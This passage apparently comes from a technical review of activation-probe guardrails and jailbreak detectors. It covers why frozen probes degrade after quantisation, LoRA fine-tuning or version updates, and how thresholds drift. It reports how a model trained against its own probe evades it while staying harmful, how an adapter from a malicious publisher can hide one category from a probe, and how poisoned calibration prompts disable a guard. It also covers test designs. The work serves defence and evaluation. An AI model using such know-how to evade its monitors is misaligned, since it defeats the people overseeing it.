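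The team also reported average scores rather than recall. Ten harmful requests that all score 0.09 have the same average as eight that score 0.12 and two that score −0.03, but Latent Guard would miss the last two. They also didn't report harmfulness scores for harmless requests after fine-tuning. If those scores had risen, Latent Guard would catch the same attacks but raise more false alarms.

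## Does a probe still work after the protected model's weights have changed?

After fine-tuning, a model may still represent harmful and harmless requests differently, while a probe that used to separate them no longer does. A linear probe gives each prompt the score w · h + b, where h is the prompt's activations and w and b are learned. If an update changes the activations by d, the score changes by w · d:

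new score = w · (h + d) + b = old score + w · d

A frozen probe keeps its old weights, constant and threshold. If w · d is about the same for every prompt, all the scores shift by about the same amount, and the old threshold becomes too high or too low. If w · d differs between harmful and harmless prompts, their scores may overlap more, and changing the threshold can't fully correct that. In both cases, a new probe trained on the updated activations may still separate the two groups well.

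Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 1.645. The table shows the effect of three possible updates.

| Update | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 64% | 5% |
| Both means fall by 0.8 | 0.92 | 33% | 0.7% |
| Both means rise by 0.8 | 0.92 | 88% | 20% |
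| Only the unsafe mean falls by 0.8 | 0.80 | 33% | 5% |

When both means fall, recall drops by almost half but AUROC stays the same. Users would also see fewer false alarms, so an operator might welcome the change. Lowering the threshold to 0.845 would restore the original recall and false positive rate. If only the unsafe mean falls, that threshold would bring recall back to 64% but raise the false positive rate to 20%.

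### How often updates damage frozen probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested the unchanged probes on updated versions of those models. Three kinds of probe were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, respectively. A fourth was trained to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that contain alarming words. Duan calls this fourth kind a refusal-compliance monitor, although its labels record whether a prompt is safe, not whether the model refuses it.

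Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, to save memory. Six used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. Duan trained three such additions, called adapters, on general instructions, safety behaviour and the removal of personal information from text, and ran each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The twelfth update used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

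With six layers and five training samples for each probe, this gave 2,520 completed tests, or cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells losing 0.05 or more | Cells ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five types | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

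Quantisation hardly affected the probes, which is unsurprising because it is meant to preserve what the model computes. Fine-tuning is meant to change the model, and its training objective does not keep the activations similar to those the probe was trained on. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage from fine-tuning comes from the changed weights, not from how the operator runs the model.

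The QLoRA results appear worse than the LoRA results, and the two aren't directly comparable. The QLoRA update used only safety data, while the LoRA rows average three adapters trained on different data.

The harmfulness probe had a median AUROC of 0.946 before any update. Across all twelve updates, which include quantisation, the median change was −0.024, and AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 35.9% of cells. Only 16 quantisation cells across all four probes had a drop that large, so the harmfulness probe must have had one in at least half of its fine-tuning cells.

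The probe's recall fell by a median of 10 points at a 1% false positive rate and 8.7 points at a 5% rate. Keeping the false positive rate fixed requires a threshold suited to the updated model, so an operator who kept the old threshold could lose more recall. The 1% figure is imprecise because the test set had at most 150 harmless prompts, and 1% of those is one or two.

Results for the other probes varied widely. The probe for personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57.1% of cells, while the probe that picks out unsafe prompts among alarming ones lost that much in only 7.9%. Duan suggests that fine-tuning can displace narrow features, such as the presence of a phone number, more easily than broad ones, such as harmfulness. One of the three adapters also directly retrained how the model handles personal information.

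None of the twelve updates was designed to remove refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to cause these losses, and the study does not show how deliberately weakening the model's safety training would affect the same probes.

### Is the information still there?

Duan retrained the probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so in most cases fine-tuning had moved the information rather than erased it.

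Realignment avoids the need for new labels. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns the new activations back into approximately the old ones. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activations:

score = w · (A h′) + b

Of the 216 cells Duan tested, 105 did not need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion for repair was lenient, requiring recovery of only half of the lost AUROC, but the results were much better than that. The harmfulness probe's AUROC returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. Realignment failed when Duan matched activations from different prompts or used a random map, so the correct pairing of old and new activations matters.

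Retraining a probe does not always restore its original score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe for information stated in a prompt while a model learned to code by reinforcement learning. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe retrained at each stage fell to 0.792, so nearly half of the loss remained. This shows that a model can also lose some of the information itself, or at least the part that a linear probe can read, although the probe in this study did not test for harmfulness.

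Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model, such as the layer, the kind of update and the probe's original accuracy. Using these predictions to choose which 30% of the cells to check found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than choosing by simple averages from past updates or at random. The predictions worked for kinds of update missing from the training data, but for a new model they were hardly better than simple averages.

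### Why Latent Guard's score barely changed

Latent Guard's average harmfulness score hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. This seems to conflict with Duan's results, but the two tests differed in nearly every respect.

| | Latent Guard | Duan's harmfulness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Similarity to two group averages | Learned linear classifier |
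| Layers | Average over all layers | One layer at a time |
| Token | Last token of the user's request | Last token of the whole input |
| Fine-tuning data | 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers | General, safety or privacy data |
| Measure | Average score of harmful requests | AUROC and recall |

The difference in measures alone could explain the conflict. In the example at the start of this section, if the average safe score rises from 0 to 1 while the average unsafe score stays at 2, AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

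The choice of token is another likely reason. Duan's probes use activations from the last token of the whole input, which represented refusal more than harmfulness in the Latent Guard experiments. The model also begins its answer from this token, so fine-tuning that changes how it answers could change the activations there more than those at the end of the request.

The fine-tuning data may matter too. Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to produce the answers, not to predict the requests, and the model had generated those answers itself, so the training may have changed it only slightly. By contrast, a safety adapter could change how the model represents a harmful request.

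Averaging over layers would also hide damage confined to a few layers, and Duan found large losses concentrated in particular combinations of probe and layer. It also matters whether Latent Guard's group averages came from the original model or the fine-tuned one, because recalculating them on the fine-tuned model would amount to refitting the detector.

A direct test would run both detectors on the same fine-tuned models and report AUROC and both error rates at the old threshold. Until someone runs that test, the Latent Guard result is best read as evidence that harmfulness information survives one kind of fine-tuning. It does not show that any frozen harmfulness probe will keep working.

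### What happens at the old threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained harmfulness probes on one public version of a model and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then measured the error rates of the same probes, with the same thresholds, on a later version. They did this for 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, making 18 tests.

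A guard "fails closed" in their terms if its false positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by half or more. Guards failed closed in ten of the 18 tests, failed open in one and did neither in seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so none of the probes had become unreliable by Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

The table shows some of the results. SFT and DPO are stages of training that turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.

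| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to assistant | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to assistant | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to assistant | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
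| Llama 3 8B assistant to Llama 3.1 8B assistant | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO to final assistant | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio is an average over many random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates. False positives rose most on harmless prompts with alarming words. At one middle layer, the probe flagged 48.0% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 5.3%.

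The update from Mistral v0.1 to v0.2 resembles the case above in which both means fall. The probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before, but at the old threshold it caught only half as many harmful ones. This is the only test in which the probe failed open, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. The new version also handled token positions differently, and the effect of that change can't be separated from that of the new weights.

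Eight of the ten tests that failed closed started from a base model and used plain text without a chat format. Few operators would build a guard on a base model and then use it to protect an assistant. Of the nine tests of later updates, two failed closed, one of which started from a base model, and one failed open. The four later training stages of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another open model, changed the false positive rate by less than a quarter. These results suggest that updates to a finished assistant are less disruptive, but the two sets of tests also differed in data and input format. An anonymous study that Shire and Kim cite found the same tendency with thresholds set at a 5% false positive rate.

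The chosen false positive rate also affects the result. With thresholds set for a 5% rate instead of 1%, five tests failed closed and one failed open. The threshold for a 1% rate lies further into the tail of the scores for harmless prompts, where a small shift in scores can multiply the number of prompts above it.

Most of these changes depend on the average and spread of the harmless scores. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old scores to match the new average and standard deviation, then counted how many exceeded the threshold. For the later updates, this predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0% when they matched only the average. In the normal-distribution example, raising the average harmless score by 0.5 increases the false positive rate from 5% to 12.6%. If the standard deviation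 also grows from 1 to 1.3, the rate reaches 18.9%.

### Which fine-tuning moves the scores most

In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B on three datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions, while PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless are meant to make models safer. After 25 training steps, the false positive rate in the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca, 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF and 34 times with HH-harmless. Longer training did not increase the damage.

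The HH-harmless data included some of the test prompts, but the PKU-SafeRLHF data did not, so the contrast between safety data and general data does not depend on that overlap. However, each adapter came from a single training run.

The safety adapters seem to have moved harmless prompts towards the side of the probe that marks them as harmful. The part of a shift that affects the score is its length multiplied by its cosine with the probe's direction. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the average shift for harmless prompts after 400 steps had a length of 25.1 and a cosine of 0.046, which gives 1.16. With Alpaca, the length was 16.1 and the cosine was −0.003, which gives −0.05. Both shifts were almost at right angles to the probe's direction, so even a large shift can have little effect on the score, but a small change in the shift's direction can have a large effect.

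Training that weakens refusal might move the scores the other way and cause the guard to fail open. Shire and Kim did not test this. Failing open would be the worse outcome for an operator, because the model would refuse fewer harmful requests while the probe missed more of them.

The AUROC losses in this experiment were also much smaller than Duan's, with a median of about 0.009 compared with 0.037. Shire and Kim don't explain the difference, but some of their other results suggest reasons. They chose the best layer for each probe, and in other layers AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. It fell by up to 0.157 when they also relaxed the penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. They averaged activations over many tokens, while Duan used only the last one. When they used only the last token in the later updates, two of the nine tests failed open, although this version also used newly selected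 layers. An operator may therefore be able to build a more durable probe.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* extends this idea with probes that describe a prompt by how similar its activations are to those of fixed reference prompts, called anchors. If an update rotates all the activations together, these similarities stay the same. These probes kept more of their performance after updates than standard probes did, but transfer between different models sometimes failed even when the information was still present.

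### Training a model against its own probe

The updates so far were made without regard to the probe. A developer can also use a probe's score as a training signal, penalising the model whenever the probe flags its answers as harmful. The model may then learn to evade the probe without becoming less harmful.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that rarely refused. One was Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had no moderation mechanism. At each step, the model answered harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe scored every token of the answers. With one probe, the training loss was:

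L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

Here z is the probe's score, which is above zero for harmful content. The first term is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from the original ones, and the constant β sets the weight of that term.

With a frozen probe, the first term of the loss fell to zero, but the answers remained harmful, and the models still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates harmful answers from 0 to 1. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers had both moved down until even the harmful ones were on the safe side of the boundary. Because the loss also rewards lower scores for harmless answers, the model can reduce it by shifting all its activations in the same direction. This is an extreme version of the example in which both means fall.

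When the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step, its direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees as it followed the changing activations. A uniform shift no longer worked for long, and the answers became much less harmful. Training a new probe at each step had a similar effect, so the improvement depends on updating the probe as the model changes.

The information remained in every case. For Llama, new linear probes trained after fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.90 whether the training probe had been frozen, updated or replaced, compared with 0.89 before fine-tuning. The 0.89 comes from a model whose refusal direction had already been removed, so a probe trained on a deliberately weakened model can still recognise harmful answers. This experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained before the removal would have kept working.

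Updating the probe did not make the models refuse in the usual way. At the selected stage of training, at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Other responses were disrupted text, empty templates or reinterpretations of the request, such as a recipe for a "bomb" dish. A new probe still scored the word "bomb" highest in that recipe, so a probe with a good AUROC can react to harmless text.

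A developer who trains a model against a probe should not use the probe's original version as a detector afterwards. The latest version or a new probe may work, but the study did not test attacks designed to evade both the model's training and the probe.

### What each repair needs

Repairs differ in whether they correct the threshold, the probe's ability to rank prompts, or both.

| Repair | Data needed | Access needed | What it corrects |
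|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Harmless prompts like those in use | New model's activations | False positive rate |
| Restandardise the activations | Harmful and harmless prompts in the original proportions | New model's activations | False positive rate |
| Realign the activations | Unlabelled prompts | Old and new activations for the same prompts | Ranking |
| Retrain the probe | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts | New model's activations | Ranking, with a new threshold |

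The easiest fix is to reset the probe's threshold. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and picks the threshold that flags the desired share of them. With 1,000 prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average false positive rate to within 4% of its target in all nine of their first tests. Recall can still change. For the Mistral model whose false positive rate had risen fifteenfold, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the threshold reset.

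The stored prompts have to be protected from tampering. A 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts allows about ten of them to score above it. If an attacker replaces ten with harmful prompts that score very high, those become the ten above the threshold, and the new threshold is higher than every harmless prompt's score. In the experiment, the guard then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Setting the new threshold from live traffic instead of stored prompts causes other problems. One method sets it to flag the same share of traffic as the old threshold did before the update. If harmful prompts increase from 1% to 5% of traffic after the update, the threshold rises to keep the flagged share constant, and recall falls to between 20.5% and 32.0%.

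Restandardisation recalculates the average and spread of each activation before the probe is applied. Shire and Kim had originally calculated these from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and restandardisation repaired their probes when they used the same balance again. When they used traffic that was 99% harmless, false positive rates were 5 to 24 times the target.

Realignment restored AUROC in Duan's tests, but it doesn't reliably restore the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 updates, including their own fine-tunes. The false positive rate remained more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. AUROC had not needed repair in these tests, so they provide little evidence about whether realignment achieves its main purpose. An operator who realigns a probe should still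 check the threshold and reset it if necessary.

### When someone else changed the weights

Who can make these repairs depends on who runs the updated model. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer has both versions and can apply any of the repairs before the customer uses the new one. The work grows with the number of customers, since each fine-tuned model may need its own threshold or map. Realignment and resetting the threshold suit this case well because the developer can reuse the same prompts each time without new labels.

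If someone downloads an open model and fine-tunes it, the original developer no longer sees its activations and can't repair the probe. The new operator can, but only with access to the probe and suitable test prompts. An operator who weakened the model on purpose can leave the probe out. A company that rents a model through an online interface depends on the provider to repair the probe.

A company may also download a fine-tuned model from a publisher it doesn't fully trust. The company has the new weights and can often get the original ones, so every repair is technically possible. But a malicious publisher could have trained the model to evade a known probe. Shire and Kim simulated this with adapters that lowered the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompts while barely changing its scores for other prompts.

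By Shire and Kim's criteria, the attack succeeded for one of three categories. In three of five training runs, recall for that category fell by at least 10 points, even with a newly set threshold, but neither AUROC nor the estimated false positive rate signalled a problem. Harmless prompts can't reveal such an attack because their scores hardly change. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, kept secret from the attacker, revealed the attack in all three runs. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack and did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

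## Which test designs reveal these failures?

Most of these failures would not show up in an ordinary test. Researchers usually combine several public datasets, split the prompts at random into training and test sets, choose a threshold and report one score. Each step can hide a detector's failure on a particular language, input length or model.

### Averages, sources and thresholds

A pooled score mostly reflects whichever group has the most prompts, as in this invented example.

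| Language | Unsafe prompts | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| French | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Thai | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 917 | 91.7% |

The detector misses four out of five Thai prompts, but its overall recall is 91.7%. If it missed every Thai prompt, its overall recall would still be 90.9%.

In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 81.8% of prompts from 17 datasets of attacks and harmless text, but it caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used collection. Weighting every dataset equally did not reveal the problem either, since the average was still 80.6%.

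Opposite changes on different datasets can also cancel out in an average. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a sentence after the user's message and took the probe's score at the end of that sentence. When the sentence only asked Llama to read the message carefully, mean AUROC over nine datasets fell by less than 0.005. On one of the nine, a set of attempts to get a password out of a chatbot, it fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

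Combining different measures into one ranking has a similar effect. *SoK* averages five measures: successful attacks, attacks that pass the guard, delay, memory use and false alarms. Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard came first because it is fast and uses little memory. It let through 59.7% of attacks on average and all 315 jailbreak prompts in Bengali.

A random split also puts prompts from the same source in both training and testing. Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 with such a split, but 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models he tested. Part of the gap may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, since those scores may be on different scales.

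Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could do well by recognizing where a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the source from the activations was right 89.1% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that this shortcut causes the gap. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed AUROC, and seven standard methods for improving generalization failed to close the gap.

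Choosing a new threshold on each test set uses information that an operator won't have. For example, it would have hidden that the frozen probe's recall halved on Mistral.

A test needs harmless prompts in the same language as the attacks and of similar length. If the attacks are in Thai and the harmless prompts are in English, a detector can get a perfect score by flagging all Thai text. David and Fomin compare the attacks in every dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. This makes the datasets comparable, but the pool has to change when the language or length of the attacks changes.

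### Did the probe learn harmfulness or wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one dataset of harmful requests per probe and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets, but detected between 0% and 43% of the requests in two harmful datasets not used in training. Probes on larger models did no better.

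To test what the probes had learned, the team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent and keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o also reworded the requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. On XSTest, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

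A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the ordinary test, so a high score there doesn't require a representation of harm. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so they could make a distinction the probes had not learned.

This is strong evidence that a probe can learn surface patterns, but the training data made that especially likely. With only one harmful and one harmless dataset, a probe can use any difference in style to separate the two classes. Fomin trained probes on 16 datasets at a time. They caught 90.8% of AdvBench, which the probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues mostly missed, but less than half of HarmBench. A language model wrote Alpaca's instructions, so GPT-4o's rewording may have made the harmless requests resemble Alpaca, which could also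 explain the rewording result.

A probe that has learned English sentence patterns will probably fail on a translation, even if the protected model represents the translated request as harmful. Researchers can check for this by running a word-counting classifier in every condition. If the probe hardly beats the classifier, the activations add little beyond word counts.

David and Fomin found that adding an instruction to classify the message raised mean AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't depend on attack-related words in the instruction. David and Fomin don't claim that the resulting probe measures harmfulness.

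### Leaving out whole attack families

Jailbreak methods leave recognizable traces, so a detector can learn to recognize the method instead of the harmful request. *Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of test. In a full-shot test, every attack method appears in training, and in a few-shot test, some do. In a zero-shot test, the detector trains only on harmless and plainly harmful prompts, then has to recognize jailbreaks it has never seen.

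Alert, the researchers' own detector, reads two sets of intermediate values from the fourth layer of the protected model and gives less weight to tokens unlike those in ordinary text. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on Llama 3 8B. About half of the test prompts were harmless, so guessing would score about 50%. AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack optimise the wording of a prompt, and CodeChameleon disguises the request as a programming task.

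| Detector | AutoDAN | Adaptive Attack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 94.7% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| Gradient Cuff | 96.2% | 81.3% | 53.4% |
| FJD (uses output scores) | 76.0% | 86.5% | 72.6% |
| JBShield | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Alert | 97.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

If the test had used only AutoDAN, GradSafe would have looked almost as good as Alert. Across three datasets and three attacks, Alert averaged 96.3% on Llama 3, 94.4% on Mistral and 90.0% on Vicuna. Its worst result was 68.4%, against AutoDAN on Vicuna.

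Alert's AutoDAN results are not fully zero-shot, because the team chose the layer after comparing activations on AutoDAN prompts. Results on the other two attacks are better evidence of zero-shot detection. The tests also estimate the false positive rate only roughly. On one dataset, the published scores imply that Alert caught all 40 jailbreaks on Llama 3 and wrongly flagged 3 of 39 harmless prompts. With so few harmless prompts, the true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 21%.

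Even if a test leaves an attack method out of the detector's training data, that data can still contain requests from the same source as the ones in the test. A strict test would leave out both the method and the source, so that the jailbreak template and the style of the underlying request are both unfamiliar to the detector.

### Did the detector or the model stop the attack?

Many studies report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer from the whole system. An attack can fail because the detector catches it or because the model refuses. *SoK* therefore also reports the share of attacks that pass the detector. For a detector that reads prompts, this share is 100% minus its recall. The table shows both measures for the 315 Bengali prompts, with Llama 3 8B as the protected model.

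| Guard reading the prompt | Successful attacks | Attacks that passed the guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | – |
| Llama Guard | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| WildGuard | 4.4% | 79.7% |
| GuardReasoner | 2.9% | 34.9% |

Llama Guard and GuardReasoner differ by 1.5 percentage points in attack success rate but by 60 points in recall. Llama 3's own refusals stopped nearly all the attacks that Llama Guard missed, and an operator who saw only the attack success rate would not know how much the system depended on those refusals.

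A test of a guard that reads answers should report recall on harmful answers only. When WildGuard read the answers instead of the prompts, only 3.5% of the Bengali attacks (11) got past it, but the model gave a harmful answer to only 4.4% (14) without any guard. WildGuard may therefore have caught as few as 3 of the 14 harmful answers.

Running the model without a guard also shows whether a defence makes attacks more successful. SmoothLLM, which has the model answer altered copies of the prompt, raised the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 22.7% to 89.3%.

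*SoK* also measures efficiency, meaning extra delay and memory, and utility, meaning the false positive rate on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that look alarming. However, the study has no harmless Bengali prompts, so it can't show whether GuardReasoner recognizes Bengali attacks or flags Bengali text too readily.

### What counts as a successful jailbreak

An answer that isn't a refusal can still contain nothing useful. Studies usually use an automatic judge to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded, but judges differ in how they define success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels, using the same underlying language model for the five that need one. On 400 English answers, F1 ranged from 81.2 for JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, to 92.5 for JADES, which divides the harmful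 question into parts and scores each.

The differences were larger on 330 answers that contained no outright refusals. The published scores imply these counts for JailbreakBench's judge:

| Human label | Judge: successful | Judge: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful (73) | 55 | 18 |
| Failed (257) | 30 | 227 |

The judge's attack success rate of 25.8% is close to the human rate of 22.1%, but the judge made 48 errors on the 330 answers, while JADES made 16. Since each label has two possible values, the two judges must have disagreed on between 32 and 64 answers.

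These errors distort the scores of any detector that researchers test against the judge's labels. A detector that reads answers and always agrees with the human labels would, when scored against JailbreakBench's judge, appear to catch 55 of 85 harmful answers, a recall of 64.7%, and to have a false positive rate of 7.3%. The errors also affect prompt-detector tests that keep only the jailbreaks that worked, as the MLJailDe tests did.

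Human labels are uncertain too, and each of Mu's two datasets came from the developers of one of the judges being compared. JADES did best on both, including the one from a rival judge's developers. The larger problem for multilingual tests is that both datasets are in English, so they don't show how well the judges work in other languages. If a judge and a guard both misunderstand Thai, the judge may label a harmful Thai answer safe and then count the guard's failure to flag it as correct.

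### Designs for the three shifts

To test the effect of language, researchers should use the same requests in every language and have speakers check that the translations preserve the meaning. Otherwise a mistranslated request keeps a label that no longer fits, as happened with some requests in MultiJail. Researchers should also translate some prompts into another language and back into English. If recall drops on these prompts, translation is causing part of the drop seen in other languages.

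Translated requests still reflect what English speakers ask and how they phrase it. The test therefore also needs prompts written by native speakers, with local slang, names and concerns. Both the translated and the native prompts should include harmless ones, some of which sound alarming in the language being tested. A translated XSTest prompt may no longer sound alarming, because "killing" a computer program can be translated with an ordinary word for stopping it.

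A test of input length should include each harmful request at every length and position. Chen and colleagues drew their requests separately for each length, so some of the variation between lengths could come from the requests themselves. The test should also include a version of each input with the same filler but a harmless text in place of the request, to show how often the filler causes false alarms.

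Three inputs are enough to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. The first has a 100-word harmful request in 1,000 words of text, a needle share of 10%. The second has the same request in 10,000 words, a share of 1%. The third has ten harmful requests in 10,000 words, again a share of 10%. Comparing the first and third shows the effect of length at a constant share, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of share at a constant length. Like the repeated needles in LongGuard, the third input may understate the effect of length.

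To test a detector on a weakened model, researchers should run the same prompts before and after the safety training is weakened, keeping the old threshold. They should then reset the threshold using harmless prompts, and finally train a new probe. The three results point to the cause of a failure.

| Old probe, old threshold | Old probe, new threshold | New probe | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
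| Fails | Works | Works | The scores shifted |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The information moved |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A probe of this kind can no longer read it |

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) comes close to this design. It tests frozen probes on models compromised by a small amount of harmful fine-tuning, using both the old threshold and one reset on harmless prompts. In one experiment, the researchers removed any prompt that the fine-tuning might have used, then fitted the probe on 400 prompts, set the threshold on 100 other harmless ones and tested the probe on 400 more.

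The frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942 across four layers and three fine-tuning runs. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.813. Frozen probes can therefore still rank prompts fairly well after a model's safety training is deliberately weakened, but the probe's lowest AUROC was barely better than that of the prompt-only classifier.

A test on a model with weakened safety training should also include a model fine-tuned on harmless data for the same number of steps. Without this comparison, researchers can't tell whether a probe failed because the model stopped refusing or because any fine-tuning would have changed its activations. They should also measure each model's refusal rate with the detector switched off, since a probe can work on a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

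It helps to write down predictions before running a test. Shire and Kim registered a prediction that damage to their probes would never decrease as fine-tuning continued from 25 to 400 steps, but the damage was greatest at 25 steps. They also checked their training data for copies of the test prompts, but had no measure of how many reworded copies remained.

### How many prompts a combined test needs

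Suppose a team wants to know whether recall has fallen from 90% to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With separate prompts in each condition, the number of unsafe prompts needed per condition is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 unsafe prompts per condition. Five languages, four lengths and three model states make 60 conditions, so the whole test needs about 41,000 unsafe prompts.

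Using the same requests in every condition lowers this number, because some requests are easy to catch everywhere and others are hard everywhere. Only the requests whose verdict changes provide evidence of a difference. If d is the share of requests whose verdict changes between two conditions, the approximate number needed is:

n = 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the detector newly misses 7% of requests and newly catches 2%, d is 0.09 and the team needs about 280 requests. The team would run about 17,000 inputs, but would only have to write 280 requests and check 1,120 translations. If verdicts in the two conditions were unrelated, d would be 0.22 and reusing requests would save nothing. The team also has to analyse the data as 280 requests, because the 60 versions of each request are not independent evidence.

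If each of the 59 conditions is compared with the baseline at a 5% false-positive rate, about three would also show a difference even if none existed. Dividing the 5% among all 59 comparisons corrects this but more than doubles the number of requests needed, to about 630.

Harmless inputs need even larger samples because acceptable false positive rates are so low. Suppose a detector flags none of 3,000 independent harmless inputs. The highest true rate p that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies:

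(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

A detector that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 per million. Showing that the rate is below 0.05%, the figure Anthropic reported for its own system, would take about 6,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

The limit applies to each condition separately, so each would need 3,000 harmless inputs, or 180,000 for 60 conditions. The team can translate or lengthen the same 3,000 texts for each condition, but it can't replace them with 300 documents cut into ten pieces each, because pieces of one document tend to cause the same errors.

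A smaller test could start with the baseline and change one thing at a time, which takes ten conditions instead of 60. The team could then combine the worst language, length and model state in pairs and all together, which adds four conditions. With 280 requests in each, the 14 conditions need about 3,900 unsafe inputs. For a guard that reads only the prompt, the team can skip varying the model state.

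### Do the shifts compound?

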